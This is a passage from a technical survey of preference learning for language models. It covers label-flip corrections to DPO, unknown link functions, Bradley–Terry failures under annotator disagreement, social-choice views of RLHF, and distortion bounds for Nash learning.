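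Distorted score gaps change the KL-regularized policy, because a gap of $d$ multiplies the relative probability of two responses by $e^{d/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, the true scores multiply the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ by 2.7 and of $b$ relative to $c$ by 55. The fitted scores give factors of 2.2 and 11. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.6 restores the factor of 55 for $b$ relative to $c$, but raises the factor for $a$ relative to $b$ to 3.8, above the true 2.7.

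A new $\beta$ rescales all gaps by the same factor, so it repairs the policy if and only if the fitted gaps are the same multiple of the true gaps for every pair and prompt. The uncertain annotators of Im and Li meet this condition. Other smooth links meet it approximately when all the gaps are small, because the curve is nearly straight around zero. The common multiple is then $1-2e$ for flips at rate $e$ and about 1.6 for probit choice. But if the true gap between two responses is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, flipping 5% of labels shrinks the first gap to 89% of its true size and the second to 66%, and no single $\beta$ corrects both.

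Kallus fixes a budget for the average KL divergence from the reference policy and chooses $\beta$ to meet it, so multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the policy unchanged. A developer therefore doesn't need to know that constant. The search for $\beta$ uses $m$ held-out prompts without labels, and the error it adds to the policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

### Correcting the loss for label flips

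If the developer knows the flip rate, the loss can take account of it. Write $m$ for the recorded winner's score lead and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss. Maximum likelihood with the right link gives

$$-\log\big(e+(1-2e)\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

This loss never exceeds $-\log e$, where $e$ is the flip rate. The limit is about 3.0 at a 5% flip rate, so one badly mislabelled comparison can have only a limited effect on training. The cap also makes the loss non-convex, so training may settle in a poor local minimum.

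Another correction keeps the loss convex. It looks for a function $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label, so that $(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(m)+e\,\tilde\ell(-m)=\ell(m)$. Combining this equation with its mirror image at $-m$ gives

$$\tilde\ell(m)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}=\ell(m)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

The second form follows because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$ for the logistic loss. The correction subtracts a small multiple of the score lead, so the loss on a single record falls without limit as the lead grows. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the lead.

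For a single pair with recorded win rate $q$, both corrected losses are minimized when $\sigma(m)=(q-e)/(1-2e)$, the win rate without the flips. If $q$ reaches $1-e$, no finite $m$ minimizes either loss. This can easily happen by chance when annotators have compared a pair only a few times.

Label smoothing looks similar, but it in effect flips the labels a second time. Its loss, $(1-e)\,\ell(m)+e\,\ell(-m)$, treats each label as right with probability $1-e$ and is minimized at $\sigma(m)=e+(1-2e)q$. This keeps scores from growing without limit, but it also shrinks them further. A true gap of 4, which 5% flips have already reduced to 2.65, falls to 2.10.

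The two corrections that undo the flips need an accurate flip rate. If the true rate $e$ is 5% and the developer assumes 6%, a true gap of 4 is estimated as 4.95, and a true gap of 5 has no finite estimate. Large gaps are this sensitive because their recorded win rates all lie close together just below $1-e$. The formulas also assume that flips are equally likely on every comparison, although annotators probably make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short ones.

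Im and Li list several variants of DPO for noisy labels, including cDPO, rDPO, ROPO and Dr. DPO, but they analyze how well the uncorrected DPO, IPO and SLiC losses tolerate noise (SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$). They measure accuracy, which is how often the trained model gives the preferred response the higher score, so distorted score gaps alone don't reduce it. They model the inputs as two clusters on a sphere, with opposite preferences in each cluster, and limit the number of training steps. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate $e$ approaches one half. In harder cases, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Flipping a quarter of the labels then multiplies the data requirement by about 4, and flipping 40% multiplies it by about 25.

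They tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements that language models might make about themselves. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and averaged the results over 10 runs. On statements about willingness to make acausal trades, the average embeddings of the two classes were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held until the flip rate was fairly high. On statements about wanting to remove safety precautions, the distance was only 5.1 and accuracy fell sooner. All three losses showed a similar pattern. Each statement in these datasets has a clear right answer, unlike a choice between two goldfish poems, on which careful annotators might disagree.

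### Scores that are linear in features

A reward model computes scores from features, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. Suppose $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a vector of features, such as the last-layer activations of a frozen network. Let $z=\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y')$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The preference probability is then $G(\theta\cdot z)$.

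A logistic fit can recover $\theta$ up to a positive multiple here even though $G$ isn't logistic. Paul Ruud gave sufficient conditions for such a result in discrete-choice models in 1983. Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) proved a general version for maximum-likelihood-type estimates. The condition is that, for every vector $b$, the average of $b\cdot z$ among comparisons with a given value of $\theta\cdot z$ is a linear function of that value. This holds when $z$ has a Gaussian or other elliptically symmetric distribution.

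The proof for the logistic loss takes only a few lines. Let $s$ be $1$ if the first-listed response wins and $-1$ otherwise, so that the loss for coefficients $b$ is $\ell(s\,b\cdot z)$. Once $\theta\cdot z$ is known, the rest of $z$ has no bearing on the label. Since $\ell$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s\,b\cdot z)\,\big|\,\theta\cdot z,\,s\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(s\,\mathbb{E}[b\cdot z\mid\theta\cdot z]\big)=\ell\big(s\,c\,\theta\cdot z\big)$$

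for some constant $c$. The equality uses the linearity condition, and there is no intercept if the developer lists the two responses in random order. Any coefficients $b$ therefore do no better than some multiple of $\theta$, so the best fit is itself a multiple of $\theta$. The multiple is the same for all prompts, and a new $\beta$ can absorb it.

The condition can fail in ordinary data. Suppose correctness adds 4 to a response's score and politeness adds 1, and the two responses in each comparison differ in only one of these features. With 5% of choices flipped, the fitted coefficients are 2.65 and 0.89, so correctness counts for about 3 times as much as politeness instead of 4 times. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) explains that when the condition fails for least-squares regression, the estimate may miss the right direction even with unlimited data,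 and derives a bound on the resulting bias.

It is unclear whether language model features meet the linearity condition. Im and Li examined final-layer embeddings of persona statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to their class mean was 0.96. The embeddings therefore seem to form tight clusters on a sphere, which is weak evidence for the condition. However, these measurements describe single statements, whereas the condition concerns differences between two responses to one prompt. Several clusters together can also violate the condition even if each is symmetric.

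### Learning a policy without knowing the link

Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization needs no such condition on the features and leaves the link unspecified. As in the derivation of DPO, the true reward equals some constant $\beta^*$ times $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy under a KL budget. The *index* $t_\theta$ of a comparison is the first response's $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ minus the second's. DPO multiplies this difference by $\beta$ in its loss.

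If some parameter setting $\theta^*$ produces the optimal policy, the preference probability is $G(\beta^* t_{\theta^*})$. Absorbing the unknown constant $\beta^*$ into the unknown curve $G$ gives $\Psi(t_{\theta^*})$ for some increasing function $\Psi$. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the responses affect the label only through the single number $t_{\theta^*}$. DPO is the special case $\Psi(t)=\sigma(\beta t)$.

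Even when the curve is completely free, three responses to one prompt are enough to determine the relative sizes of the gaps. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ exactly as often as $y_2$ beats $y_3$, the two gaps are equal, so $y_1$ leads $y_3$ by twice as much. The win rate of $y_1$ over $y_3$ is then the height of the curve at double the gap. A rich enough set of comparisons determines every gap up to one common multiple, which has no effect once the KL budget is fixed.

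Kallus proposes three learners:

- **Profiled.** For each candidate policy, this learner finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels and uses the resulting likelihood to judge the policy. The policy converges to the optimal one, but the theory gives no rate, and the objective has a rough surface that is hard to optimize.
- **Orthogonalized.** This learner smooths the labels to estimate the win rate at each value of the index, and uses that estimate as the link. Its objective is built so that errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. It can't tell an index from its negative, so the developer has to check the sign against the labels afterwards.
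- **Ranking.** No curve is needed here. The learner takes one comparison that the first-listed response won and another that the first-listed response lost, and tries to give the first comparison the higher index. It maximizes the share of such pairs that it gets right.

The exact ranking objective is a step function, which gradient methods can't optimize. Kallus replaces it with a logistic version called pairs-of-pairs DPO. If $s_i$ is the recorded winner's lead in comparison $i$, DPO averages $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ over comparisons, while pairs-of-pairs DPO averages $\log(1+e^{-s_i-s_j})$ over pairs of comparisons. The convergence theorem covers only the exact objective.

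For simple policy classes, the orthogonalized and ranking learners both have error bounds of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ with $n$ comparisons. For rich classes, the bounds can differ widely. In one case that Kallus works out, the rates are roughly $n^{-1/4}$ for the orthogonalized learner and $n^{-1/12}$ for the ranking learner. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the orthogonalized learner and 4,096 times as much for the ranking learner.

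#### The experiments

The synthetic experiment gives each policy a context of 20 random numbers and asks it to choose among 10 actions. The policies are small neural networks, the reference policy is uniform, and each run trains on 1,000 comparisons. The labels follow the link

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

where $u$ is the reward gap. At $s=0$ the link is logistic, and an action that leads by 1 wins 98% of the time. At $s=1.5$, the largest shift, the same lead wins only 56% of the time, but a lead of 2 wins 94%.

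Kallus ran this experiment 1,000 times and compared rewards at a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO's reward fell as the shift grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was robust to small shifts but lost reward at larger ones because it still contains a logistic loss. The orthogonalized learner had the highest reward at every shift, and the profiled learner's reward was lower but stayed roughly level.

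The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model generated two responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the "true" rewards. Kallus rescaled the reward gaps to a standard deviation of 1 and drew labels from a similar family of links without the factor of 4. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed alike under the logistic link. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from logistic, while the three alternatives degraded less and pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable.

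This is weak evidence about language models. Each run used only 400 labels, in 25 updates on batches of 16 comparisons. Each setting had four runs, evaluated on 64 prompts from the same set as the training data. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The links were also gentler than in the synthetic experiment. Without the factor of 4, a shift of 1.5 turns gaps of 1, 2 and 3 into log-odds of 0.62, 1.36 and 2.23, which is close to a simple rescaling.

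#### What the method assumes

The theory requires the same choice curve for all prompts. If annotators flip 2% of labels on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, no single curve describes their choices. If we know only that the higher-scored response wins more than half the time, by an amount that may vary between comparisons, we can learn from the labels which response has the higher score, but generally not by how much. Disagreement about which response is better is a different problem, because there may be no common score.

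The policy class must also contain the optimal policy. If it doesn't, each of the three learners approaches the best policy by its own criterion. Kallus notes that these policies can differ, and the theorems no longer bound their distance from the optimal policy.

### Learning the link for a fixed set of items

Statisticians have long alternated between estimating a link and estimating the scores that go into it. Weisberg and Welsh (1994), in *Adapting for the Missing Link*, fit regression coefficients with a standard link, smooth the data to estimate a new link, refit the coefficients, and repeat. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, applies a similar scheme to players with one score each. The scheme starts from a logistic fit, then replaces the logistic curve with the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates. A standard algorithm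 finds that curve exactly by pooling neighbouring values whenever they are out of order. Refitting the scores is harder because the problem is usually not convex with the new curve.

The pooled curve has flat stretches, so two players with different scores can get a predicted win rate of exactly one half. Yamasaki treats this as a useful way to declare a tie when the data can't separate two players, and ranks players by their average predicted win rate instead of their scores. The curve can also give a player zero probability of winning. If that player then wins, the log loss is infinite, so the main experiments use squared error.

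In simulations with a heavy-tailed Cauchy link and between 25 and 400 players, learning the curve improved win-rate predictions for unseen pairs in many settings and improved rankings in most. Yamasaki attributes the gain to correcting the link when there were many players or many matches. With very little data, the gain came instead from the learned curve, which made the extreme scores from the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit less extreme. Some of the ranking improvement also came from declaring ties on doubtful pairs.

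*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers comparisons whose results depend on circumstances, such as which team plays at home, as well as on the items' strengths. Its method estimates the strengths and the covariate effects without specifying the link. The method needs one continuous covariate that varies widely enough to outweigh the other influences on the result, and it fixes that covariate's coefficient at 1 to set the scale. The simulations used about 100 items, one comparison per pair and normally distributed noise. A logistic model overestimated one item's strength by 0.167 on average (true value 0.46) and another's by 0.088 (true value 0.23), while the semiparametric biases were below 0.01. The logistic estimates of the two covariate effects had almost no bias.

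The strength errors are less serious than they look. They are 36% and 38% of the true values, which is close to rescaling both strengths by a common factor, and a new $\beta$ would absorb that. The bias was even larger, at 0.206, when the noise was logistic with a smaller spread than the model assumed. In that case the curve had the right shape, and the fit was wrong only because the coefficient fixed at 1 prevented rescaling.

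The accurate estimates of covariate effects may also result from the study's design. Song and colleagues built the scale-setting covariate from the other two covariates, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, plus independent noise. They then gave those two covariates direct effects of −0.5 and 0.5, which exactly cancel their influence through the scale-setting covariate. In this special case, a logistic fit finds the right effects under any symmetric link. Song and colleagues suggest instead that the large number of comparisons dilutes the influence of the wrong link, but more data doesn't change the value to which a misspecified estimate converges.

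### The price of learning the link

Song and colleagues also ran their simulation with noise that matched the logistic model exactly. For the same two items, the semiparametric estimates had biases of −0.070 and −0.045, while the logistic estimates had biases of about 0.012 in size. The biases in the covariate effects were about 0.03 for the semiparametric method and below 0.002 for the logistic fit. The semiparametric method's computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so it is too slow for large collections of responses.

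A flexible curve can also fit noise. Yamasaki found that repeated rounds of updating made predictions worse and that a single update of the link was usually best. Cross-validation can set the number of rounds, but it requires refitting the model many times.

Kallus's theory is more encouraging for policies. If the link is smooth enough, the orthogonalized learner's error from estimating it disappears faster than the error from learning the policy, so with enough data, not knowing the link adds almost no error. Consistent with this, the orthogonalized learner performed best in the synthetic experiment even when the logistic link was correct. But not knowing the link did cause instability when Kallus trained Qwen3, where the profiled and orthogonalized learners gave noisy results even though both mixed 5% of the logistic curve back into the estimated link to avoid flat regions where training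 would stall.

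## When no single score fits the comparisons

Annotators who each follow the Bradley–Terry model can produce pooled choices that violate it. Suppose that annotators fall into types, and that type $u$ chooses by Bradley–Terry with its own scores $r_u$. A randomly drawn annotator then prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$p(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sigma\big(r_u(y)-r_u(y')\big)\Big].$$

This generally differs from $\sigma$ applied to the average score gap, because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. Once a type is almost certain of its choice, a stronger preference adds almost nothing to the probability.

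In the two-type example of Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. In the pooled choices, the second response beats the first 50.2% of the time, the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, and the second beats the third 52.0% of the time. Majorities order the responses second, first, third, so there is no cycle. But if log-odds were additive, the log-odds of the second beating the third would be 0.31, and they are actually 0.08.

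### Triangle curl

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with the curl of the log-odds. Write $f(y,y')$ for the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$. Then

$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1).$$

For the running example, this is 0.201 + 2.944 − 0.405 = 2.740. To get one number for a whole set of preferences, Wills and colleagues draw three responses independently and average the squared curl. This *triangle curl*, $\mathcal{I}$, is zero exactly when log-odds add along chains, and therefore exactly when Bradley–Terry scores exist.

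A single set of scores can fit transitive majority preferences slightly worse than it fits a cycle. For the three equal groups whose rankings of three poems form a cycle, each log-odds around the cycle is 0.69, so the curl is 2.08. This is less than in the running example, where the majority preferences are transitive. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the cycle gives all three poems the same score, and its loss exceeds the level set by annotators' disagreement by 0.057, compared with 0.059 in the running example.

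Triangle curl also bounds this excess loss, which is at most $\mathcal{I}/24$ when the scores are free. The logistic loss has curvature of at most 1/4, so a fitted log-odds that differs from the true one by $e$ adds at most $e^2/8$ to the excess loss. If each response's score is its average log-odds against a random opponent, the mean of $e^2$ is exactly $\mathcal{I}/3$, the smallest value any scores can achieve.

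If we also assume that all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. Neither bound on the part due to curl depends on network size, so a larger network cannot remove that part.

Suppose each response in the running example is equally likely on every draw. Three draws are all different with probability 2/9, so $\mathcal{I}$ is about 1.67 and the upper bound is 0.07. The actual excess is 0.039, lower than the 0.059 over distinct pairs because a third of independently drawn pairs match a response with itself and add no excess. With $\delta$ just under 0.05, the lower bound is only 0.0007, which proves that some excess remains but gives little information about its size.

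### Independent winners and losers

The guarantee of Pukdee and colleagues for synthetic pairs needs only that the winner and the loser be independent given the prompt. If their distributions are $p_+$ and $p_-$, the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

Each response contributes its own factor, so Bradley–Terry holds.

Conversely, if preferences fit Bradley–Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but it need not be the one the developer collected. In human comparisons, independence usually fails even when Bradley–Terry holds. If a dull poem wins, its opponent was probably duller, so knowing the winner tells you something about the loser. Independence is therefore a useful condition for designing synthetic data, but a poor test of whether human data fit Bradley–Terry.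 Independence can also fail when a developer merges two synthetic datasets for the same prompts, each with its own pair of generators, because the winner is then a clue to which dataset the loser came from.

### How the fit treats groups that disagree

The logistic fit ranks responses by weighted win rate, which can give a different order from ranking by average score. In the two-type example, the second response has the highest average score, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. But as the third response's share of the draws rises from 2% to 4%, the fit's top-ranked response changes from the second to the first, at a share of about 3.7%. The annotators who give the second response a 9 can't prevent this, because they already choose it over the third 99% of the time.

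The amount of noise in people's choices also matters. When all three responses are equally frequent, the first leads. If Shirali and colleagues halve every score gap inside the logistic curve, which makes everyone's choices noisier, the second response takes the lead. But halving all the scores doesn't change the order of their averages.

Their summarization example has three equally common types:

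| Type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks it first. The curl is zero because the short and long summaries tie and medium has the same log-odds, 0.013, against both. Bradley–Terry scores therefore fit the pooled choices perfectly, and neither checking held-out loss nor changing how often each pair is compared would reveal a problem. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy for the fitted scores raises the probability of medium relative to short by 14%, whereas the average scores would raise short relative to medium by a factor of 28. Zero curl guarantees that some scores fit the pooled choices, but those scores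 may not match any person's scores or the average across people.

In the Pew survey question about electric vehicles, the third of the four answers had the highest weighted win rate at equal frequencies, although all three political groups ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned to neither party. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and found that changing the frequencies could reorder the answers in 306 of them and change the top answer in 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the order.

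The weighted win rate is called the Borda count in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red has 7 pairwise wins and blue has 6, so the fit favours red, although a majority puts blue first. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count ranks one response above another if everyone prefers it, but can go against a majority's preference between two responses.

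Overruling a majority isn't always a mistake. In the running example, the better choice between the divisive $a$ and the widely acceptable $b$ depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record.

### Why anonymous labels can't reveal average reward

One natural goal is to maximize the average reward across annotators. Shirali and colleagues defend this goal based on what comparisons can identify. Adding 5 to all of one annotator type's scores changes none of that type's choices, so it shouldn't change the result of combining the types either. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type violates this requirement. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards satisfy it, and weighting each person equally gives the average.

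The argument fixes the zero point of each person's scores, but the choice model sets the unit. A gap of 1 between two scores means log-odds of 1 that the person chooses the higher-scored option. Someone who answers erratically therefore has small gaps and little effect on the average, however much the outcome matters to them.

Even with this unit settled, anonymous comparisons don't determine the average. In a variant of an example from Shirali and colleagues, two populations choose between two responses. In the first population, everyone scores response 1 ahead by 0.41. In the second, 90% score it ahead by 0.69, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10 behind. Response 1 wins about 60% of comparisons in both populations, and a tiny adjustment to the 0.69 makes the match exact. Its average lead is 0.41 in the first population and −0.38 in the second. If each person labels one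 comparison and leaves no identifier, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for any continuous link. They take any population, multiply its scores by a large number $\gamma$, and add indifferent people until the original population makes up a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward stays the same, but the labels approach coin flips as $\gamma$ grows. An algorithm whose data requirement depends only on the average reward would have to recover the ranking from labels that contain almost no information about it.

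### What annotator identifiers add

Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations, even if that person is anonymous. Suppose each annotator compares the responses twice, with independent noise. Both labels favour response 1 with probability 0.36 in the first population and 0.40 in the second. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the choice probability across people in the second population.

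Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. Let $h$ be the average score gap between two responses and $V$ its variance across types. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\text{gap}_u)]\approx\sigma(h)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,V.$$

DPO keeps only the first term, while the corrected loss keeps both and estimates $V$ by dividing the variance of the choice probability by $\sigma'(h)^2$. Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice, because a separate model learns from pairs of different comparisons how one person's answers are correlated, then predicts what would happen if someone answered the same comparison twice. Without annotator information, no M-estimator can estimate $V$ consistently.

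In a simulation, Shirali and colleagues arranged 40 responses in a circle and created three equally common types of people, whose favourite responses were 10 steps apart. DPO trained the policy to concentrate on the middle type's favourite, although the average reward was highest near the other two favourites. The corrected loss moved the policy towards those two responses.

The expansion is less reliable when a few people hold extreme views, because the variance doesn't indicate which side those views are on. In the population where 10% are offended, the corrected solution nearest to DPO's raises the estimated lead of response 1 from 0.41 to about 0.49, further from the true value of −0.38.

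If every type labels every comparison, a direct loss can recover the optimal policy for the average reward. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common types and keep only the comparisons on which they all agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that everyone prefers $y$ rather than $y'$ are the product of the types' individual odds:

$$\prod_{u}e^{r_u(y)-r_u(y')}=e^{K\,(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y'))},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Fitting DPO to the unanimous comparisons, with the score gap multiplied by $K$, therefore gives the right answer.

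Discarding the comparisons on which types disagree wastes a great deal of data. Ten types who are all nearly indifferent between two responses agree on only about one comparison in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy must discard the disagreements. Roughly, this is because how often each split occurs depends on how the types' reward gaps spread around their average, so a loss that learned from splits would give different answers for populations with the same average reward.

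They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, relabelled by three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and mid-length text. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test cases, and the version trained on unanimous labels agreed on 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. But they redrew the three types' labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the extra labels they discarded.

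A less wasteful option for a developer who can identify the types is to train a reward model for each type, average their outputs, relabel the comparisons with the average, and then run DPO. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing several models.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Average utility can't be recovered exactly from anonymous labels, but we can try to bound how far a method falls short of the best achievable average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more decisive choices. (They write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but we use $\beta$ for the KL penalty.) The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest average utility that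 any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method learns from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable when each user labels one comparison. Suppose that a small minority has utility 1 for response $a$ and 0 for everything else, while the majority has a tiny utility for everything except $a$. Choose the size of the minority so that every preference probability is exactly one half. The labels then give no hint that $a$ is special. But the minority's strong preference falls on the flat part of the logistic curve and the majority's weak one on the steep part, so $a$ has the higher average utility. As the majority's utility shrinks, the ratio approaches

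$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

With many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\kappa)$. If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D(\kappa)$ is about 2.34.

Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this limit. It learns no scores. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

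$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y\succ y')-p(y'\succ y)\big],$$

where both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The game is symmetric, so the solution wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The slope of the logistic curve limits how much utility a policy can give up while still winning half its comparisons, and the limit is a factor of $D(\kappa)$.

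The results of Gölz and colleagues compare as follows for large $\kappa$:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |

RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis assumes the policy can represent any distribution. With no KL limit, their distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, or about 5.5 when $\kappa=4.6$.

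The exponential result relies on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. One response, $c$, appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The KL limit keeps $c$ rare, so the trained policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$. Their scores depend almost entirely on their comparisons with $c$, and a tiny group of people who strongly favor $b$ can give it a higher score than $a$, even though $a$ has far higher average utility. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, distortion has no upper limit.

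This construction doesn't cover comparisons drawn from the reference policy itself, which many developers use. For that case, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about $\kappa$ and leave the rest open.

### What Nash learning gives up

Like RLHF, Nash learning ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one response to the other in a comparison. With no KL limit, it always produces $a$ in the running example, because $a$ beats both of the others. This gives 40% of annotators the response they like least. In the summarization example, it always produces the medium summary. When utilities are rescaled to between 0 and 1, that summary has an average utility of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the short or long one. The ratio of 1.33 is within the guarantee of 2.07 for $\kappa=4$, but Nash learning does no better here than DPO.

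The method also needs preference probabilities for pairs of responses, and training has to solve a game, typically by self-play. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a developer might want the language model to produce it 60% of the time, so that the minority's preference is still represented. Softmax probabilities computed from Bradley–Terry scores meet this target. But Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable way of turning preference probabilities into the game's payoffs can guarantee a unique solution that matches such a target, even when Bradley–Terry holds.

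A system that knows something about its users can give them different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as users who share a setting. Its algorithm approaches the limit $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, using one comparison per user. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

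In a test on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the algorithm's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The algorithm requires each user's group memberships in both training and use. Its error for a group depends on how many of that group's members appear in the data, so small groups need more data.

### The case for ordinary RLHF

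Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can overrule majorities. They answer that developers usually pay for one label per comparison. In their model, exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1 and a response's Borda count is the number of opponents it beat. The fit then ranks a response first if it won all its comparisons, and reproduces the ranking given by the labels if they form a consistent one.

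Xiao and colleagues allow for preference cycles and cite a proof that, even with three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) takes the prevalence of cycles as a sign that reward-based alignment is statistically fragile. But a cycle among poor responses does little harm if one good response is preferred to all of them.

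The fit agrees with the sampled labels, which may not match the majority of annotators, and this weakens the defence. Suppose three independent annotators each label a different pair from the running example. Response $b$ wins both its comparisons with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or 43%. Response $a$, which a majority prefers to each of the others, wins both only 33% of the time. A reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. If it can't distinguish a thousand similar prompts, their single labels average out to preference probabilities, and the fit again ranks responses by weighted win rate.

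Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities largely incidental and attribute it to labelling costs. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair and fitting the logistic loss to the winners. When every pair appears equally often, this ranks responses by how many opponents they beat by majority, a method called Copeland's rule. In the running example, the resulting order is $a$, $b$, $c$.

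Majority voting discards the size of each majority, so 55% counts as much as 95%. Identifying a 55% majority correctly 95% of the time also takes about 270 labels, compared with one label for a 95% majority. If the majority votes form a consistent ranking, the score gaps that determine the KL-regularized policy have no finite optimum.

### Losses built for other voting rules

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses that work on individual labels without a separate vote. Let $\Delta$ be the score gap between the two responses, and let $s$ be 1 if the first one wins and −1 otherwise. Their *Soft Kemeny* loss is $\sigma(-s\Delta/\tau)$. As $\tau$ shrinks, the total loss approaches the number of labels that the ranking contradicts. Kemeny's voting rule picks the ranking that minimizes this number. In the running example, with one expected comparison per pair, the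 order $a,b,c$ contradicts 0.90 labels on average and the order $b,a,c$ contradicts 1.00. When the majority preferences contain no cycle, the majority order minimizes the number of contradicted labels however often each pair is compared, which is an advantage over the weighted win rate.

Soft Kemeny also loses information about score gaps. If majorities are consistent, widening every gap always lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimize it. The loss isn't convex, and its gradient nearly vanishes on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order by a large gap.

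The *Soft Copeland* loss adds a penalty that keeps the scores finite:

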